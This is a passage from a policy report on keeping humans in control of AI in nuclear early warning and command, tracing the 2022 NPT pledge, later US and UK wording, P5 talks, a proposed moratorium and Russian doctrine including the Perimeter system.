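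The broad reading also requires that the officer be able to look at the track itself, with its speed, height and predicted point of impact, and be free to say no. Much of the control would have to be exercised long before that night by the people who chose the training data, set the confidence level that triggers an alert, tested the classifier on unusual objects and approved its latest update. Petrov had part of this control in 1983 because he could see the satellite's raw picture. Without it, he would still have been reviewing a machine's output, but with no picture to check it against.

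The opposite error is harder to handle under either reading. If the classifier mistakes a real missile for space debris and leaves it off the display, there is no output for anyone to review, so the narrow reading provides no safeguard. The broad reading does apply, because withholding a report affects what the leader knows as much as sending one does. But no crew can look at everything a radar picks up, so the broad reading must allow machines to discard some tracks. For those tracks, human control can only mean testing how often the machine discards the wrong ones.

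The broad reading is better on which steps the pledge covers, because it is hard to say what "informing" includes if not a warning of missile attack. The narrow reading is closer to the text on what people must do at those steps, because the pledge's 25 words do not require raw data, a minimum time or a test. The pledge therefore probably covers the classifier but requires very little of the people who use it. It would clearly forbid a link that sent the classifier's label straight into a launch procedure, but none of the three governments has said that it wants one.

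Outsiders also cannot check whether an officer studies the track or just clicks a button, and the three governments did not offer to report on it.

### British and American wording, 2022 to 2024

Britain had made its own promise a few weeks earlier. According to the Arms Control Association, its defence AI strategy of June 2022 committed it to maintaining "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", and strongly encouraged the other nuclear-weapon states to do the same. Unlike the pledge, the strategy names AI and allows for its use in strategic systems. But political control means that elected leaders command the weapons, and a prime minister could keep full control while relying on a false warning from a classifier. Britain and its two partners widened the British promise by adding "informing" to the joint pledge.

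In October the Biden administration put the pledge into its Nuclear Posture Review, the document in which each US administration sets out its nuclear policy, with two changes. The United States would keep "a human 'in the loop'" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use. The word "terminate" makes explicit that the pledge covers orders to stop a nuclear exchange, which the July wording only implied.

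"In the loop" replaced "control and involvement", and this change might matter more. The Pentagon had defined the phrase in 2012 for weapons that require a human to select and authorise each target, as distinct from weapons with a human "on the loop", who can stop the machine but need not approve its actions. The definition concerns shooting at targets, so applying it to warning takes some interpretation. With the classifier, an officer in the loop would have to approve the label before it went further, while an officer on the loop would watch it go up the chain automatically and could call it back. The July wording arguably permits both arrangements, since someone who can cancel an alarm has some control and is certainly involved, but the October wording seems to permit only the first. Petrov was apparently on the loop, since the alarm of 1983 seems to have gone up the chain without his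 approval.

Congress used different wording in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year, which says AI should not undermine the principle that carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use requires "positive human actions". This is more demanding than "involvement" because a person must act, not merely be present. But as the Arms Control Association quotes it, the principle covers only how the president's decisions are carried out, not the information on which they are based. An AI system that wrongly warned the president of an attack would not violate it, provided that people carried out any launch order.

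| Text | What people must do | Which steps | AI mentioned in the promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK defence AI strategy, June 2022 | Keep political control | Nuclear weapons in general | Yes |
| Three-power pledge, July 2022 | Keep control and involvement | Informing and executing decisions on use | No |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Keep a human in the loop | Informing and executing decisions to start or end use | No |
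| US defence act for 2025, section 1638 | Take positive action | Execution of the president's decisions | Yes |

The act does not cancel the pledge, since Congress set a minimum and the executive can promise more. Of the two American texts, however, the act has the force of statute and the narrower principle. A later administration could therefore drop "informing" from its policy without violating that principle, though the Trump administration kept the word in its 2026 report to the NPT parties. The Arms Control Association lists no separate French policy text from these years, so the joint pledge seems to matter most for France, where it is the main public commitment on the subject.

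### Why only three governments signed

Russia could not have signed the paper, whatever it thought of human control. In paragraph 1 the three governments condemn its "unprovoked and unlawful war of aggression against Ukraine" and its "reckless nuclear actions", and call on it to stop its "irresponsible and dangerous nuclear rhetoric".

China's reasons are less clear, and the three may never have asked it to join. Beijing would have had several objections unrelated to warning. Joining would have meant endorsing the condemnation of Russia. In paragraph 2 the three call on all relevant states to adopt moratoriums on producing fissile material for weapons, and China kept such a moratorium out of the conference's own text, according to the Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy's *2022 NPT Review Conference* (2022). In 5(iii) they commit themselves to openness about doctrine, budgets and modernisation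 plans, and China has long been reluctant to reveal information about its forces. China was also publicly quarrelling with the United States and the United Kingdom over their plan to supply Australia with nuclear-propelled submarines. Chinese diplomats called the plan a "flagrant violation" of the treaty's purpose, according to Wan's *The 10th review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI.

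For these reasons, the absence of Russian and Chinese signatures is almost no evidence of either government's views on paragraph 5(vii). It is unclear whether either government replied to the pledge during the conference. Russia's objections at the closing meeting were about the draft final document.

The United States, the United Kingdom and France could have made the pledge on human control easier for Russia and China to sign by proposing it as a one-sentence declaration. The leaders' January statement, which was short and accused nobody, could have been the model. Instead, the three states put the pledge in the same paper as a condemnation of Russia, which turned a promise that all five might have been able to make into a Western position. Five months into the war, however, it may have been politically impossible for them to sign anything with Russia.

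### What the non-nuclear-weapon states wanted

Other governments criticised the three-power paper over its treatment of nuclear threats. The paper rejected nuclear rhetoric meant for "military coercion, intimidation or blackmail", but held that nuclear weapons should serve defensive purposes and deter aggression. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Blocks NPT Conference Consensus Over Ukraine*, Austria, Costa Rica, Ireland and others replied that all threats of nuclear use are wrong and that sorting them into types is unhelpful.

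*Measures to reduce the breadth of risks associated with nuclear weapons* (2022), a paper by Austria and 16 other states, including Mexico, Kazakhstan and Nigeria, is more direct about automation than the paper by the three nuclear powers. The governments wrote that automation has made error and rapid escalation more likely, and they listed the vulnerability of early warning networks to cyberattack among the factors that add to the risk of a detonation. They asked the nuclear-armed states to protect command systems, to report regularly on alert levels and on measures against accidental use, and to negotiate an end to launch on warning.

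Ending launch on warning would make any false alarm less dangerous, including one from a classifier that mislabels a track. The three-power pledge keeps a person in the chain but leaves the forces as they are. The Austrian group's proposal is more thorough, but it depends on governments that had repeatedly declined to make that change, and none of the group's 17 states has nuclear weapons to take off alert. The pledge, by contrast, came from states that run or rely on a warning system.

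### The sentence on disruptive technologies

A subsidiary body of Main Committee I worked on nuclear disarmament and security assurances. In the NPT Review Conference's *Draft Report of Subsidiary Body 1* (2022), dated 12 August, the body's chair proposed a list of immediate measures for the five nuclear-weapon states. Under one measure, the five would commit to "better understand and minimize vulnerabilities" arising from "potentially disruptive new technologies and cyber capacities", and to avoid any actions involving these technologies and capacities that could increase nuclear risks.

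The second half of this sentence would have required a state considering a machine-learning classifier for its warning radars to study first how the classifier might fail or how an enemy might fool it. If the classifier made nuclear war more likely, the state would have had to do without it. Hacking into another country's warning network would also have been hard to reconcile with the text. The commitment would have applied to Russia and China as well as the three Western powers, and that item contained no exception for national security. Its weakness was that each state would have judged for itself whether its actions increased the risk. The chair's draft did not mention AI or early warning, and it did not include the three-power formula on human control.

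The sentence was dropped before the president's final text of 26 August, issued as the NPT Review Conference's *Working paper of the President on the Final Document* (2022). Williams (2024), in *The nuclear order and emerging technologies*, quotes a slightly longer version and attributes it to that text. Her version probably comes from one of the drafts in between, of which there were at least six according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2022 NPT Review Conference*, a list kept by a disarmament group that monitors these meetings. Her main criticism, that nobody had explained how the five were to carry out such a commitment, holds for every version.

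It is not publicly known who objected to the sentence. The subsidiary body met in private, and according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review*, most of the nuclear-armed states indicated that they would send the chair written corrections to the committee's draft.

Under the milder commitment in the final text, the five would intensify their dialogue, among themselves and with non-nuclear-weapon states, on subjects including "the potential implications of emerging technologies". This would have required them to discuss AI, or at least a category that includes it, but would not have restricted which systems they installed.

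Other parts of the same item were more closely related to warning. The five would have kept their weapons at "the lowest possible alert levels" and developed procedures to "increase the time available for decision-making", a stronger commitment than the three-power version, which only required them to allow enough time. They would also have worked on crisis-proof communication lines and on agreements to notify one another and exchange data. All of this was "without prejudice to national security", which is a large exception when the subject is alert levels.

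Perhaps the most useful provision called on the five to report on these commitments to later sessions of the Preparatory Committee and to the next Review Conference. They would also have expanded their standard reporting form to cover risk-reduction measures and submitted national reports twice in each review cycle. A non-nuclear-weapon state could then have asked Russia or the United States in a public meeting what it had done to lengthen decision time, and cited a commitment if it got no answer.

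### Why the tenth Review Conference failed

The conference came close to agreement. According to Wan, no committee or subsidiary body had reached consensus on a text by the end of the third week, so the chairs wrote papers on their own authority. The president, Gustavo Zlauvinen of Argentina, turned these into a draft final document, while a Finnish ambassador led negotiations among a smaller group of states at Finland's mission. Zlauvinen circulated the last revision on 25 August, the day before the conference was due to end.

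Many governments disliked the draft final document. The non-aligned states wanted disarmament steps with deadlines, and others thought the text weaker than the commitments made in 2000 and 2010. They did not raise these objections when the draft came up for adoption, and Russia was the only state that openly opposed it, according to the Arms Control Association's *10th NPT Review Conference*. Some observers called the result "consensus minus one".

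The dispute was over Ukraine. Russian forces had seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, and the draft expressed grave concern about military activity near it. The draft also stressed the need for "Ukraine's competent authorities" to control such facilities, a passage that the Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy singles out as one Russia could not accept. According to the summary record of the NPT Review Conference's closing meeting, the Russian representative, Andrei Belousov, said that his delegation had one main objection, to five paragraphs that were obviously political. He did not identify them there, saying that everyone already knew the objection. He said that he had asked for changes to the wording, not for deletion, and he disputed that Russia was alone, saying that many delegations disagreed with the text.

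For the first time, two review cycles in a row had ended without an agreed document. In 2015, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States had blocked consensus in a dispute over the Middle East.

The conference's failure is weak evidence against agreement on warning or AI, because neither caused it. If Russia objected to only five paragraphs, as Belousov said, it was prepared to accept the passages on emerging technologies, alert levels and decision time. China did not oppose the document. This is some evidence that all five nuclear-weapon states could agree to discuss the subject and report on it, although a delegation that expects to block a text has little reason to contest its other paragraphs. The stronger sentence on technology had already been removed by then, and the remaining text was recorded as a working paper by the president, which committed no state to anything.

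## 2022 to 2026: the five-power dialogue after the invasion of Ukraine

Because Russia did not accept the draft of August 2022, the five powers began meeting again without an agreed instruction to discuss emerging technologies. On 2 and 3 February 2023, almost a year after the invasion of Ukraine, experts from all five met in Dubai to discuss how to reduce the risk of nuclear war. According to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Nuclear-Weapon States Meet in Dubai* (2023), each government sent officials from its foreign and defence ministries and from its armed forces. The five had promised roughly this mix in December 2021 for a working group on doctrines and risk reduction.

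The next known meeting was in Cairo on 13 and 14 June 2023. The United States was then the chair, according to Fox Business' *US organizes nuclear weapons meeting with China, Russia, France, UK*. The State Department said that the experts had discussed strategic risk reduction and "nuclear doctrines and policy", according to Interfax's *U.S., China, France, Russia, UK discuss strategic risks at expert level*, and it welcomed the presence of defence officials. The White House called the meeting routine, although it took place while the United States was arming Ukraine against Russian forces.

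### Chairs and meetings

The table lists the meetings that the chairs or the press have described.

| Date | Place | Chair | Subjects made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 February 2023 | Dubai | Probably the United States | Reducing the risk of nuclear war |
| 13–14 June 2023 | Cairo | United States | Strategic risk reduction, doctrines and policy |
| 29 February 2024 | Riyadh | Russia | None |
| 23 July 2024 | Geneva | Russia | None |
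| 4 December 2024 | Dubai | China | Doctrines |
| Two meetings, the later in December 2025 | Not announced | United Kingdom | Doctrines, perceptions of strategic risk, practical steps to reduce it |

The list of meetings is probably incomplete. According to SIPRI, Russia took the chair in August 2023 and kept up contact among experts, but convened no further meetings that year. But the organisers of an unofficial roundtable in Geneva that December counted five working-level meetings in the previous twelve months, of which only those in Dubai and Cairo are easy to identify. The other three may have taken place before August, or the organisers may have counted contacts that SIPRI did not regard as meetings.

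The five published much less than they once had. After a meeting in Washington in 2012 they issued a long joint statement, which mentioned that delegates had toured the American centre that handles missile notifications. For the meetings since 2024, the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* reprints only texts by individual chairs. Russia's two press releases give the date, the place and the names of the participants. China reported "a candid discussion on nuclear doctrines", which the five had agreed was timely. The United Kingdom, which took over as chair in September 2025, told the NPT parties that it had supported a network of young experts from the five countries.

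An essay on the British chair in the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* describes the exchanges on doctrine as "largely static", with formal presentations that did little to test how one government might misread another. According to the essay, Russia and, to a lesser extent, China had resisted agreeing to additional risk-reduction measures, although they had recently been willing to discuss specific tools. Formal presentations are unlikely to reveal much about warning systems, because an official can explain when his country might use nuclear weapons without saying which software would warn its leaders of an attack.

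The chair has changed about once a year since 2023, so another government probably took over from the United Kingdom in the late summer or autumn of 2026. If the five followed the order of their earlier meetings, that government was France.

### Whether the five discussed AI

The public evidence suggests that AI in early warning or nuclear command was not a separate item on the agenda of the P5 process, at least up to the end of 2025. None of the statements by the Russian, Chinese and British chairs mentions it, though they are too short for this to prove much. A roundtable held in Geneva in December 2023 provides better evidence. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *P5 Experts' Roundtable on Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2023) reports a recommendation to add AI and nuclear weapons to the official agenda, "initially at the working level". The participants knew how often the officials had met,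 so they would presumably have known if the subject was already on the agenda. The five may still have touched on it while presenting their doctrines.

The idea of raising technology in this forum is older. Williams (2020), in *Remaining relevant*, a paper for King's College London, argued that the NPT would become irrelevant if its parties ignored emerging technology. She wanted the five to do three things:

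- discuss particular technologies and scenarios in their meetings, such as a cyberattack on the satellites used for command and control;
- invite a panel of technical experts, who could brief the delegations remotely beforehand because the meetings were short;
- report their conclusions to the Preparatory Committees and the Review Conference.

Williams also explained that the NPT parties had been slow to take up the subject because other disputes occupied them, their procedures adapted slowly, and many governments did not want to discuss non-nuclear weapons in a nuclear forum. The last objection has some merit for hypersonic missiles but very little for warning software, which is part of the nuclear system.

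Her proposal had little visible effect on the five. They held talks on doctrine, where she had expected technology to come up naturally, but the chairs' statements mention neither a technical panel nor any conclusions on technology. A similar idea reached the Review Conference by another route. In February 2020 the Stockholm Initiative, a group of non-nuclear-weapon states, called on nuclear-armed states to minimise "potential vulnerabilities emerging from disruptive technologies and cyber threats". The sentence that was dropped from the 2022 conference's drafts used very similar words.

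In June 2023, Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the Arms Control Association that the five powers could pursue risk reduction in the P5 process. He first suggested a common system for notifying one another of missile launches, which he thought could lead to other measures, including keeping a human in the loop for the command, control and use of nuclear weapons. The chairs did not announce agreement on either measure in their statements up to December 2025.

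The experts in Geneva worried that operators would trust AI's readings too much, that someone might manipulate early warning systems, and that several AI systems might work against one another. They suggested that the five jointly declare that a human would always remain in the loop in nuclear command, control and communications, a declaration the UN Security Council could endorse. They also wanted the five to compare their AI terminology, explain how AI would affect their doctrines, and share good practice from national safety reviews. The organisers stressed that their summary was not a consensus document.

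These more technical suggestions might be easier to carry out than the declaration, since governments could compare review procedures without revealing what their sensors can detect. But nearly three years later, the five had made little progress on any of them. Kimball wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (September 2026) that the nuclear-weapon states had failed to hold sustained discussions on how each would put human control into practice.

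### What experts from the five countries thought

The fullest comparison of the five powers' views on this subject comes from outside government. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini 2023) reports on a European Leadership Network project funded by the US State Department. The network commissioned non-governmental experts to survey the literature on China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom, and did its own research on the United States from open documents. The experts discussed their surveys at a first workshop, and a second brought together analysts, scholars, defence practitioners and people from private companies, with participants from all five countries.

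At the second workshop, participants played two tabletop exercises in which they believed an adversary had put AI into its nuclear command system or was using AI-enhanced tools. Many preferred traditional systems to AI for both early warning and data analysis, though younger participants tended to trust AI's output more. Players were also more likely to accept AI advice that agreed with what they already believed, so a leader inclined to escalate would find a recommendation to escalate more persuasive. They asked for separate warning systems that did not all depend on the same AI data, and the American requirement for two kinds of sensor follows the same reasoning. Saltini does not say how many people played, and an exercise among experts is weak evidence of how officers would behave if real missiles appeared to be on the way. But the finding on confirmation bias suggests that a human in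 the loop might not help much if that person already expects an attack.

Saltini found that experts in all five countries saw AI as useful for early warning and decision support, and that open sources from all five implied that fully automating a decision to use nuclear weapons was unacceptable. Each government also worried that a rival might adopt advanced AI first. But the sources for these findings were uneven.

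| State | Early warning | Decision support | Human role in nuclear decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Officials wanted better warning; experts saw a use for AI | Officials and experts saw a use for advanced tools | Officials promised a human in the loop |
| United Kingdom | Experts saw a use for AI | Officials and experts saw a use for AI | Officials promised political control |
| France | Officials and experts saw a use for AI | Officials saw a use for AI | Officials said humans would always play a role |
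| China | Officials wanted better warning; experts saw a use for AI | Officials and experts saw a use for AI | Officials had not addressed AI in nuclear systems; experts expected humans to decide |
| Russia | Experts saw a use for AI | Experts saw a use for AI | Experts agreed on a central role but debated its extent |

Saltini had no official Russian sources on any of these uses of AI, so the agreement among the five states partly reflects the views of experts rather than official positions. Many of the other states' official texts are about military AI in general rather than its nuclear uses. French officials, for example, barely discussed AI in connection with nuclear weapons, partly because they thought the technology too immature. The table dates from late 2023, and China's and Russia's official positions became clearer afterwards.

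The five powers differed on what "human in the loop" means, and Saltini thought their doctrines would lead them to use AI differently. A state with a no-first-use policy would want AI mainly to detect an incoming strike and to help its forces survive and retaliate. A state that might use nuclear weapons first could also want faster warning and advice on a limited strike. This was her inference from doctrine, which no government had confirmed.

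### The case for a moratorium

Saltini recommended that the five stop putting the riskiest AI models into the most sensitive parts of nuclear command. She scored risk on two scales. The technological scale covers how transparent, general, capable, scalable and reliable a model is. The other scale concerns integration, meaning where in the system a model sits and how much it does without supervision. She rated the possible places as follows:

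- **Low impact:** monitoring the health of equipment, choosing communication paths, training.
- **Moderate impact:** analysing sensor data, cyber defence, logistics.
- **High impact:** suggesting courses of action in a crisis, identifying preparations for a launch, identifying targets.
- **Very high impact:** autonomous retaliation.

The moratorium would apply to large language models and other foundation models (large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks) where the impact is greatest. It would last until such models were "entirely interpretable" and their technological risks solved. She argues that these models can be confidently wrong, that attackers can manipulate them, and that nobody can reliably trace how they reach an answer. There are also few real nuclear crises to learn from, so developers would have to train the models on synthetic data.

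This is a strong argument for keeping a language model away from a president's list of options, but it is less useful for early warning. The moratorium as Saltini defines it would probably not cover the radar classifier in the earlier invented example, because the classifier is a specialised model rather than a foundation model and analyses sensor data, which she rates as moderate impact. Yet a false reading from it would pass into every later step. Saltini partly recognises the problem when she warns that an unreliable specialised model for analysing satellite images could be very risky. Rating warning as high impact would be a simple fix, but it would make the moratorium harder to accept, because all five countries see warning as a promising use for AI.

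A moratorium would also be hard to verify, and each state already feared falling behind. Saltini did not propose a way to verify compliance, but she hoped that a pause would itself start discussion of verification. The condition for lifting the pause is so strict that a government might read the proposal as a permanent ban.

Her smaller proposals were for the five to describe in their national reports how they manage the risks of AI, and to tell one another which uses of AI they fear most. Reporting would fit existing NPT practice. She also wanted a joint laboratory where the five could test their AI applications for weaknesses, but this seems much less likely, because a state would be showing its rivals how to fool its systems.

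### The Preparatory Committees of 2023, 2024 and 2025

Saltini had already called for a moratorium in July 2023, in an essay in *Protecting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in turbulent times* (Kobieracki, Biontino and colleagues 2023), and suggested that the coming Preparatory Committee could be a "springboard" for it. The session, held in Vienna that summer, was a poor venue for the proposal. SIPRI calls it contentious, and after objections led by Iran the chair did not issue his factual summary even as a working paper. China submitted a paper on reducing nuclear risks which, its representative later recalled, urged one state, evidently the United States, to stop deploying a global missile defence system. This shows how widely the parties' ideas of nuclear risk differed.

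AI entered the record of the second session, held in Geneva from 22 July to 2 August 2024. The chair, Akan Rakhmetullin of Kazakhstan, wrote in the United Nations' *Chair's summary* (2024) that "some States parties" supported further work by the nuclear-weapon states on risk reduction, including work to limit the potential of emerging technology, "such as artificial intelligence and offensive cybercapabilities", to multiply nuclear risks. In another paragraph, some parties cited the unknown impact of "new and disruptive technologies" as a reason to pay more attention to the risks of nuclear deterrence. Neither passage mentions early warning, decision support or human control.

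The phrase "some States parties" is not a reliable count. At the closing meeting, China's representative, Shen Jian, said that it was very difficult to get such numbers right, and Egypt and Austria also objected to how the chair had attributed views. The United Nations' *Summary record of the 16th meeting* (2024) records no speaker raising AI. The parties argued about disarmament, the treaty banning nuclear weapons, Iran, Syria, Israel and the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. The sentence on AI may have been acceptable to everyone, or it may have been too minor to dispute when delegations had received the revised text only that morning.

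Rakhmetullin concluded that the text would not win consensus and issued it as his own working paper. Several non-nuclear-weapon states had asked him to go back to his first draft. Egypt's representative complained of a familiar pattern in which the nuclear-weapon states press for changes to a balanced draft before anyone can debate it in public. If the five objected to a sentence on warning systems in a future text on AI, they might do so privately, as may have happened in 2022.

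The summary also suggests that it may be hard to get states to report on AI in their nuclear systems. Some nuclear-weapon states said they decided how much to disclose according to "strategic realities and their national security interests". Other states wanted formal time to question the five on their national reports, and wanted those reports twice in each review cycle, much as the failed 2022 document would have required.

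The third session, in New York in the spring of 2025, was supposed to agree on recommendations for the Review Conference. The chair, Harold Agyeman of Ghana, circulated draft recommendations on 5 May and a revision on 8 May, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 NPT Preparatory Committee*. The parties adopted neither these nor his draft decision on strengthening the review process, but they set the dates of the 2026 conference and chose Viet Nam to preside over it.

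Accounts of the session point to several accumulated disputes rather than a single objection. The Arms Control Association's *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting* lists the war in Ukraine, China's nuclear build-up, American weapons in Europe and Russian ones in Belarus, threats to the moratorium on nuclear testing, and the five powers' failure to negotiate on disarmament. *NPT Preparatory Committee concludes without adopting recommendations*, from the advocacy group Reaching Critical Will, blames the five and "a handful of their friends" for refusing to disarm. The five were also divided over reporting. The UK Government complained in its national report that some other nuclear-weapon states lacked transparency. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in its *Statement on Strengthening the Review Process Specific Issues* (2025), said that transparency, reporting and accountability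 could not replace disarmament, and that the countries with the largest arsenals should act first.

This disagreement matters for warning systems because reporting is probably the least demanding commitment on AI that the NPT parties could adopt, and China was already wary of reporting in general. Because of the failure in 2025, the Review Conference also began without any agreed language on technology to build on.

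### After New START

New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty had already lost much of its practical value when Russia suspended its participation in 2023. It had no rules on warning software, and the notification agreements of 1971 and 1988 did not depend on it. Its expiry therefore removed no protection against a false alarm from an AI system.

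At the five powers' 2013 meeting in Geneva, Russia and the United States briefed China, France and the United Kingdom on how they were carrying out New START. By 2026 the agenda had changed because Moscow and Washington no longer had a working treaty to report on, and Washington wanted talks that included China. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, had said in 2023 that the size of China's arsenal would influence any limits on American forces after 2026.

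As chair, the United Kingdom supported this approach, backing American efforts to intensify discussions among the five, including through "proposed multilateral strategic stability talks" (UK Government, *This treaty has been a truly vital pillar of international peace*). A British ambassador told a parliamentary forum in June 2026 that stronger dialogue of this kind had been one of the country's aims at the Review Conference, according to British Pugwash (2026). But Kimball wrote in September that the Trump administration, after promising a "new era" of multilateral arms control, had failed to engage constructively with either China or Russia on nuclear weapons.

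If such talks begin, warning systems could come up naturally, since strategic stability depends partly on whether each side trusts its own warning. The talks would also have to cover warhead numbers, which would leave less time for warning systems, and China has long argued that the United States and Russia must cut their much larger arsenals first. Williams warned in 2020 that without arms control or regular dialogue, states are more likely to assume the worst about how a rival's new technology fits into its nuclear plans. The lapse of New START has made such assumptions more likely. AI in a warning system is particularly hard for a rival to judge, because satellite images can be used to count missile silos but do not show software.

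## How Russia's and China's positions developed

Outsiders depend heavily on what Russia and China write about the software in their nuclear systems. Both governments have written far more about the decision to launch than about warning. Russia's nuclear doctrine treats data from its warning system as a possible ground for launch, but its documents on AI barely mention nuclear weapons. China has written more than Russia about military AI, and its nuclear policy centres on a promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

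### Russia's doctrine and "reliable data"

Russia has claimed the right to respond earlier than Soviet procedure allowed in 1983. At the Valdai forum in October 2018, Vladimir Putin said Russia would fire once its warning system had established that missiles were heading for Russian territory, and he ruled out a preventive strike.

In June 2020 Russia put this option into a public document, the Basic Principles of State Policy on Nuclear Deterrence. One of the four conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons is the arrival of "reliable data" on a launch of ballistic missiles against Russia or its allies. The November 2024 revision keeps this condition and adds a similar one for a massed launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic vehicles that cross the Russian border. In both versions the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons.

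These conditions permit a nuclear response but do not require one. Ukraine was already sending large groups of drones across the border when the revision appeared, and it continued to do so without drawing a nuclear response.

Neither version defines "reliable data" or specifies who judges it, although the phrase is the closest Russian doctrine comes to a standard for warning. The 2024 condition makes that judgement harder. Few other events look like a ballistic missile on both satellite and radar, but drones and cruise missiles fly low and appear among civilian traffic and decoys, and someone has to decide whether there are enough of them to count as "massed". Machine learning is well suited to sorting such tracks. There is no public evidence that Russia uses it for this purpose in nuclear warning, but the revision made more of the doctrine depend on classification.

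Russia's nuclear doctrine also lists an attack on critical state or military sites that would disrupt its nuclear response as a possible ground for nuclear use. In May 2024 a Ukrainian drone strike damaged an early warning radar near Armavir, in southern Russia. An attack on a sensor can therefore reduce the quality of Russia's warning data and also fall under this provision.

### Perimeter

Russia has a backup command system called Perimeter, which English-language writers often call the Dead Hand. It is meant to carry a launch order to the missile forces after an attack has killed the leaders or cut their communications.

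Soviet engineers developed Perimeter in the 1970s, tested all of it together in November 1984 and put it on duty a few months later. The system relies on missiles that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads and broadcast the launch order in flight. The United States kept transmitters on some of its missiles for the same purpose until 1991. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* in December 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on duty.

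Accounts of how Perimeter works rest on testimony, chiefly that of Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear command links. According to him, leaders would switch the system on in a crisis, and sensors would then monitor for the light, radiation and ground shock of nuclear explosions. The system would also check whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If there had been explosions and the links were dead, a small crew in a deep bunker would have the authority to launch the command missiles. The American journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed Yarynich and others, reported in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that Soviet officials had considered a version without the crew and rejected it.

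This evidence does not support claims that Perimeter can start a nuclear strike by itself or that it now contains modern AI. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the rocket forces, said in 2018 that Russia had improved the system, but he gave no useful detail. Former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the Dead Hand as a threat during an online quarrel with President Trump in July 2025, but he revealed nothing about how the system operates.

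If Yarynich was right, Perimeter is a hard case for any promise of human control. People would carry out the launch, so the system would pass a test that covers only execution. But the bunker crew would know almost nothing beyond what the sensors had reported and could not call anyone to ask. A commitment on "informing" decisions, like the one in the 2022 pledge, would have to address those sensors.

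Yarynich thought that Perimeter made war less likely. A leader who doubted an alarm could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would still be possible, instead of firing before the first impact. This is a serious argument, at least while the sensors work, and it means that a blanket ban on automation in nuclear command could leave a Russian president less time to decide.

### What Russia told the United Nations

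In a December 2024 resolution, the UN General Assembly asked governments for their views on military AI. Russia's reply, which the Arms Control Association dates to the same month, accepts human control over weapons and equipment that use AI as "an important constraint" (unofficial translation). It also accepts that the human who decides to use force bears responsibility, and it describes several ways of exercising control.

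But Russia opposed the use of the following terms in international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them:

- "meaningful human control";
- "forms and degree of human involvement";
- "context-appropriate human control and judgement";
- "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability".

The comment is about military AI in general, and its wording fits a drone better than a warning centre. But the last group of terms, which includes reliability, traceability and explainability, would matter most for early warning. For a hypothetical radar classifier that labels a track as a missile, reliability is how often the label is right, traceability is a record of the data and updates behind it, and explainability is whether the duty officer can find out why the label appeared. Without these terms, diplomats could still write that a human must decide, but they would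 find it much harder to address the quality of the information that person relies on.

Russia prefers each state to make its own rules. Its defence ministry adopted a concept for weapons that use AI in 2022, and in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons its diplomats have argued that existing humanitarian law is enough and that governments should choose their own forms of control. Saltini notes that Moscow links progress in AI to its sovereignty and international standing, which would make it reluctant to accept foreign standards even if it did not object to their content.

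### Does Russia object to the wording or to any limit?

Russia says it objects to vague vocabulary, and that may be its only objection. Its complaint about definitions is accurate. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, found little clarity on what states mean by human control, meaningful human control or a human in or on the loop. Russia's own 2026 national report uses comparable language, giving human judgement a "decisive role" in the nuclear field. Russia also apparently did not object to the passages on emerging technologies and decision time in the failed 2022 document.

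There is evidence that Russia objects to any limit, not only to vague wording. Its list covers nearly every term that other governments have offered, including some, such as reliability, that engineers routinely define and measure. Russia could propose its own definitions, but it has generally resisted the negotiations that would produce them, and it has voted against UN resolutions on military AI. According to the European Leadership Network's essay on the British chair, Russia also resisted further risk-reduction measures among the five. Its absence from the 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul is not evidence either way, because the organisers did not invite it.

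Neither explanation fits all of this. Russia seems willing to accept a principle, provided that the text contains no test by which other governments could judge its conduct. If so, it would have little trouble accepting a general sentence about human responsibility for nuclear use, or one on warning that left every detail to national discretion. It would probably reject a sentence requiring reliable or explainable warning software. The other powers could check this more easily than by negotiating a treaty text if they added "including in early warning" to Russia's own phrase about a decisive role for human judgement and saw whether it objected.

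### Russia's conditions for talks

Since the invasion of Ukraine, Russia has also disagreed with the Western powers about whether to talk at all. When Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023, he said that any return would require an answer on how to count the British and French arsenals. In January 2024 the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, rejected an American proposal for talks on strategic stability because he saw no basis for them while the West supported Ukraine against Russia. The United States held that the two countries should manage nuclear risk regardless of their other disputes. In 2023 Russia also stopped sharing data on its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military openness (*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, War on the Rocks, 2026).

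Moscow applied these conditions selectively. In 2024 it refused the bilateral talks but, as chair of the P5 process, convened meetings in Riyadh and Geneva. In 2025 it offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired, but Trump did not take up the offer, according to Gulf Today (2026).

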